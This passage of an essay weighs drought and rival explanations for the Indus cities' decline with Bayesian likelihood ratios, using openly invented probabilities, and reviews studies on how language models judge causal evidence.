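Take two explanations for the empty cities: a drought, and a river that changed course. All the probabilities here are invented.

| Finding | Probability if drought | Probability if the river moved | Ratio if found | Ratio if looked for and not found |
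|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake sediments from the right century are dry | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Cities on unmoved stretches of river emptied in the same decades | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 0.72 |

The dry sediments work like a hoop test, because finding them helps the drought explanation only a little and failing to find them hurts it a lot. The cities on unmoved stretches work like a smoking gun. If the two explanations start with even odds and both findings turn up,

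odds = 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94

We can multiply the ratios only if the findings are independent given each explanation. If cities on unmoved stretches could empty together only in a dry century, the second finding would imply the first, so the sediments would add nothing and the odds would be 10 to 1. A second dry lake would also add little, because one drought dries both lakes, just as five newspapers can copy one press release.

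The odds also compare only two explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, advise against testing an explanation against its bare denial, because "not drought" makes no definite prediction. They recommend naming the rivals. Leaving one out can badly distort the result. Suppose that a collapse in trade would produce the two findings with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. With equal starting probabilities for all three explanations,

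P(drought) = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.58

The evidence is the same as before, but the probability of drought has fallen from 0.94 to 0.58.

This calculation treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but in history they often aren't. Fairfield and Charman discuss research on Latin American presidents who broke their promises to protect local industry, either to serve voters or to profit from the reforms. Since the presidents could have had both motives, Fairfield and Charman suggest five hypotheses instead of two, from "primarily" one motive to "primarily" the other. They admit it's hard to say exactly where "primarily" ends and "mostly" begins. The Indus case has the same difficulty, because a drought could be the main cause of the decline or one of several.

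### How much each finding should count

In a 2022 book, Fairfield and Charman measure evidence in decibels, the unit used for sound. López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper (2026), in *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis*, explain the conversion:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 1 is 0 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30 decibels. Researchers can add decibels instead of multiplying ratios. Fairfield and Charman assign 30 decibels to their example of a smoking gun, the lame sheep in a Sherlock Holmes story.

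The scale is convenient, but someone still has to choose the numbers. López and colleagues imagine a researcher who asks whether elites or weak institutions brought an authoritarian leader to power. Nine of twelve observations point to the elites, including a secret memo about the plan. If the memo has a ratio of 50 and every other observation has a ratio of 5 in favour of the explanation it supports, the combined evidence favours the elites by 156,250 to 1. A colleague who reads the same documents but gives the memo a ratio of 2 and the other observations 1.5 gets about 15 to 1.

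López and colleagues therefore propose counting the observations on each side and ignoring their strength. They assume that if the elites were responsible, more than half of all the evidence a researcher could have found would point to them, and otherwise at most half would. For nine observations out of twelve, their formulas give a ratio of about 21 if every share that an explanation allows is treated as equally likely. If the rival explanation is instead assigned the share that best fits the count, which is exactly half, the ratio is about 2.7. Both ratios narrowly pass the suggested thresholds, which are 20 for the first and 1 for the second.

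Counting pieces of evidence avoids having to judge how strong each one is, but people can still disagree about how to count, since a bundle of forty letters could be one observation or forty. Counting is also unreliable if some causes leave more traces than others. A drought leaves marks in caves and lakes across a region, while a quarrel between merchants may leave none, so a count could favour drought even if the quarrel was the cause. López and colleagues sensibly suggest calculating how much bias would overturn a result, but nobody knows how much bias there is in the evidence for the Bronze Age.

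Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that putting numbers on this kind of evidence is partly arbitrary. They think the numbers are most useful for showing exactly where two scholars disagree. Bennett, in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, concludes that the explicit Bayesian version "holds promise, but not yet proof" of improving on ordinary process tracing. In one early application, *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* reanalyzed the evidence in a prominent article on climate politics and largely agreed with its authors.

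### The Indus droughts and their dates

There is quantitative evidence for the climate half of the Indus explanation. *River drought forcing of the Harappan metamorphosis*, by Solanki and colleagues, infers that severe river droughts lasting decades to centuries probably struck the basin between about 4,400 and 3,400 years ago. Nobody measured the river at the time, so these are estimates from climate records and simulations.

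According to Harappa.com's summary of *River drought forcing of the Harappan metamorphosis*, the rainfall estimates are averages of three simulations that start 6,000 years ago. The researchers compared the estimates with mineral deposits from Sahiya Cave and got an R² of 0.46, so the simulations account for a little under half of the variation in the cave record. This is decent support for the estimates, because the deposits are physical evidence from the period, but deposits from one cave can't confirm rainfall across a whole river basin.

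The step from less water to people leaving has no such check. It depends heavily on dates, and sources link the departures to different droughts. Archaeologists usually put the start of the cities' decline at about 3,900 years ago, after the droughts began, so the drought explanation passes its hoop test. But a press release about the study (Nature Asia, 2025) links major deurbanisation to the last drought, from 3,531 to 3,418 years ago. That drought began more than 350 years after the decline did, so it could have prolonged the decline but not started it. Harappa.com's summary instead matches the abandonment of settlements in the central Indus region with the longest drought, which lasted over 160 years.

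With several long droughts to choose from, a match is not surprising. Daily Sabah's *Centuries of drought, not war, doomed Indus civilization* reports that there were four, each longer than 85 years. One lasted 164 years and the last one 113, so together they covered at least

164 + 113 + 85 + 85 = 447 years

of a period of about 1,000. An event with no connection to the climate, dated at random within that period, would fall in a drought at least 45 per cent of the time. If a drought that caused the decline was certain to coincide with it, the coincidence has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.447, or about 2.2. If the dates could be wrong by 50 years either way, an unrelated event could appear to match a drought about 80 per cent of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.25.

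If an extracted link starts with the invented probability of 0.555 used earlier, this evidence would raise it to between 0.61 and 0.74. But this increase may count the same evidence twice. If the author made the claim because the dates coincide, the starting probability already includes the coincidence. A historian can use either the author's opinion or the records behind it, but shouldn't combine them as if they were independent.

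The reported dates also don't establish that the droughts began before settlements moved closer to the Indus. Nature Asia reports that the move began 4,500 years ago, "probably" because droughts were affecting the water supply, but the study's abstract dates the droughts from about 4,400 years ago. Both dates are rounded, so the hundred-year gap may not be real.

### What the rival explanations would have left behind

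Mahadevan writes that DEMOCRITUS can list other possible causes of the decline, including changes in the river's course, conflict, disease, shifts in trade and social stratification. This is a good use for a language model, because omitting a rival explanation can distort the odds. He also suggests checking how close each rival is to the climate claims on the system's map. That distance comes from statements the model generated, so researchers may be able to use it to find questions, but not as evidence. To choose between the explanations, someone has to work out what traces each would have left in the ground.

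| Explanation | Traces it predicts | Why they may not settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | Decline across dry areas, whichever channel the towns stood on | Towns that traded with each other could also decline together |
| River shift | Decline along the old channel while towns on other channels survive | A channel can also dry up for lack of rain |
| Conflict | Burnt layers, injuries from weapons | Scarce water can cause fighting |
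| Disease | Unusual burials, damage to bones | Many fatal infections leave no mark on bone |
| Loss of trade | Fewer foreign goods before people left | A low river can stop the boats |

Several of these rival causes could also be steps in a chain that starts with drought. A decline in foreign goods would count against drought only if it began before the rains failed, so archaeologists would need to date both changes closely.

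Harappa.com's summary describes two changes that fit a drought. People moved east and south to areas with steadier water, such as the Ganges plains, and farmers adopted hardier crops such as millets. However, people would also have left for better-watered land if their river had changed course. The switch to millets is better evidence that a lack of rain affected farmers, but if the new crops worked, the drought may have been survivable, and something else may have made people leave.

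A missing trace can be evidence too. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, borrows the example of feeling in a pocket for change. Finding none is strong evidence that the pocket has none, because the search would almost certainly have found any that was there. Suppose that war leaves burnt layers that excavators would find 80 per cent of the time, and that 5 per cent of peaceful sites have similar layers. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts the odds of war to about a fifth of what they were. If excavators have dug so little that they would find the layers only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, and finding none barely changes the odds.

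That makes the "not war" in Daily Sabah's headline a bold claim. The study's abstract mentions no evidence about war. An extraction program that read the article could correctly record both "drought doomed the Indus civilization" and the claim that war did not, although the abstract states neither. The press and one of the study's authors, Solanki, both helped to strengthen the claim about drought. Daily Sabah quotes Solanki as saying that the decline "was driven" by repeated river droughts, without the abstract's "may have".

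### Timing, mechanism and analogy

In 1965, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before treating an association as causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the timing, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, plausibility, coherence with existing knowledge, experiments, and analogy with similar cases. Hill was thinking of diseases caused by people's work and surroundings, where doctors can usually compare many patients. Most of the list is hard to apply to a single event, which leaves mainly timing, a plausible mechanism and analogy.

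Timing is the only one of the three that can rule out a cause, since an effect can't come before its cause. The four Indus droughts also allow a crude comparison of doses. If drought drove the decline, the longest and driest droughts should have done the most damage, after allowing for how fragile the cities already were. But that allowance can be adjusted to fit almost any result, so someone would have to state it before looking at the dates.

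Hill thought a plausible mechanism was helpful but warned against demanding one, because plausibility depends on what people know at the time. He quoted a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous to blame typhus on the vermin aboard an emigrant ship, although lice do spread typhus.

On analogy, Hill argued that after thalidomide and rubella had harmed unborn children, doctors should accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy. Mahadevan suggests that DEMOCRITUS might connect the Indus decline with the troubles of the Akkadian Empire and Egypt's Old Kingdom, which scholars have also linked to a dry period about 4,200 years ago. But a list of societies that collapsed during droughts is weak evidence without a list of those that survived them. If long droughts had struck eight in ten societies that collapsed and eight in ten that survived, the likelihood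 ratio would be 1.

### Mechanisms are cheap to invent

A plausible story can connect almost any two events. This was a weakness of historical explanation long before language models, but thinking of a mechanism and defending it used to take some effort. A model can write a fluent one for any link in seconds. Suppose it would do so for 99 per cent of true links and 95 per cent of false ones (invented figures, though probably not far off for current models). The existence of a mechanism then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, which makes it practically worthless as evidence that the link is true.

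*Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026) describes a model that was given the circumstances of an explosion on a ship with a drunken crew and attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour. When the system also had records of similar accidents, it correctly identified propane gas as the cause. Alcohol vapour does burn, so the first answer had a possible mechanism, but the model apparently based it on the most striking detail in the story.

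A quick way to test a mechanism that a model proposes is to ask the same model to explain the opposite outcome. It can say that drought would empty a city because the harvests failed, or fill it because farmers came in search of food and water. In the Indus case, drought supposedly drew settlements towards the river at first and later drove people away from the cities. Both could be true, because the rains might have failed before the river did. But if drought can explain both arrivals and departures, neither gives the explanation much support unless it predicts when each should happen.

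TASO's guide quotes a warning by the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel about "just so" stories that explain away awkward facts one at a time. They advise that the more a researcher changes a hypothesis to fit the evidence, the more important it is to find and test new predictions. The same remedy works for a mechanism proposed by a model. If a low river ruined the cities by stopping the boats, foreign goods should have become scarce sooner in towns that depended on boats than in towns with good roads. Archaeologists could look for that pattern, and a model can help by suggesting it, provided it makes the prediction before it is given the finds.

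### How language models handle the evidence

The closest tests come from accident investigations, which also explain single events from incomplete evidence. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, gave models case files on accidents, vehicle defects and server failures. A model read a few opening items and requested others from an index of neutral titles. It then either named a cause and closed the case, or left the case open and listed the missing evidence. For accidents and defects, the right answer was the official report's finding, which was often that investigators could not determine the cause.

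Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84 per cent of cases. It closed all 23 test cases that the officials had solved, but also 17 of the 41 that they had left undetermined. In 91 per cent of its answers, it presented as established something that the evidence only suggested.

In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were missing. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. Gemini named the loss of power and wrote that its cause could not be determined, but still closed the case. The failure was partly one of choosing the wrong classification, since the answer expressed much of the right doubt, but a program that kept only the final cause would lose that doubt.

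Bi and colleagues then removed the evidence on which a conclusion rested, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of other items. Gemini's rate of closing cases was only 7 points lower without the crucial evidence, which suggests that it often closed cases whether or not that evidence was present. After training, a much smaller model's rate was 26 points lower without the crucial evidence. Training also raised the share of its answers that were both correct and not overstated from 3 to 43 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for Gemini. The main judge, GPT-6 Sol, had also written the training examples and may have given higher scores to answers in its own style, so Bi and colleagues repeated the scoring with two other judges.

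A model can score well without weighing the evidence. A rule that ignored the files and guessed from the type of investigation scored 83.0 per cent on average across solved and unsolved cases, slightly better than Gemini's 79.3. A model asked about a lost civilisation could similarly answer "drought" because that is the usual explanation in articles about such places.

On historical questions, models are better at writing a coherent account than at supporting it with evidence. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, had historians write 400 questions about China's imperial examinations, with detailed marking criteria. The best of 18 models scored about 28 out of 100 on questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro met 49 per cent of the criteria for overall evaluation, but 27 per cent of those for reasoning from evidence and 12 per cent of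 those for integrating different viewpoints, where no model exceeded 23 per cent. Gao and colleagues conclude that models handle conflicting records badly and often reach conclusions without a full chain of evidence or a correct timeline.

The low totals partly reflect demanding criteria, and only 97 of the 10,891 criteria concerned viewpoints. The best of the models, which all date from 2025, did well against historians on the reasoning questions, but historians who could consult their books were far ahead on terms and facts. The models' weakness on facts is serious for a causal explanation that relies on dates, because a persuasive argument with the wrong dates can put the effect before the cause.

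In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani (2026) found that models also rarely revised their first explanation as new evidence arrived. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents could run experiments to find a fault, but they often failed to use the evidence they obtained. In 91 per cent of sessions, an agent saw evidence that separated the true fault from an alternative before it gave its diagnosis, but only 30 per cent of the diagnoses in those sessions were right. That evidence usually came from a single experiment.

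Specific criticism can help a model correct its causal errors. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) tested models on causal scenarios and then tried to correct their mistakes. GPT-5.2 got 96.3 per cent right at first. Feedback on the outcome alone fixed 24.5 per cent of its errors, while criticism of the causal reasoning, such as pointing out a shared cause it had overlooked, fixed 77.6 per cent. But there were only about 50 errors, and the researchers knew in advance which answers were wrong. Criticism also made some weaker models abandon correct answers, so a historian who doesn't know the answer could introduce errors by challenging every causal link.

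The form of the question also affects how well a model estimates likelihoods. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking directly for the logarithm of a likelihood ratio gave exaggerated values that often favoured the wrong side. Asking how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10, worked better. *LEAP* (2026) shows the model one piece of evidence at a time, so that earlier pieces can't influence its judgment, and labels each piece with the family of sources it comes from. Both methods could be adapted to rival explanations of the Indus decline, but they were built for forecasting, where estimates can eventually be checked against the outcome.
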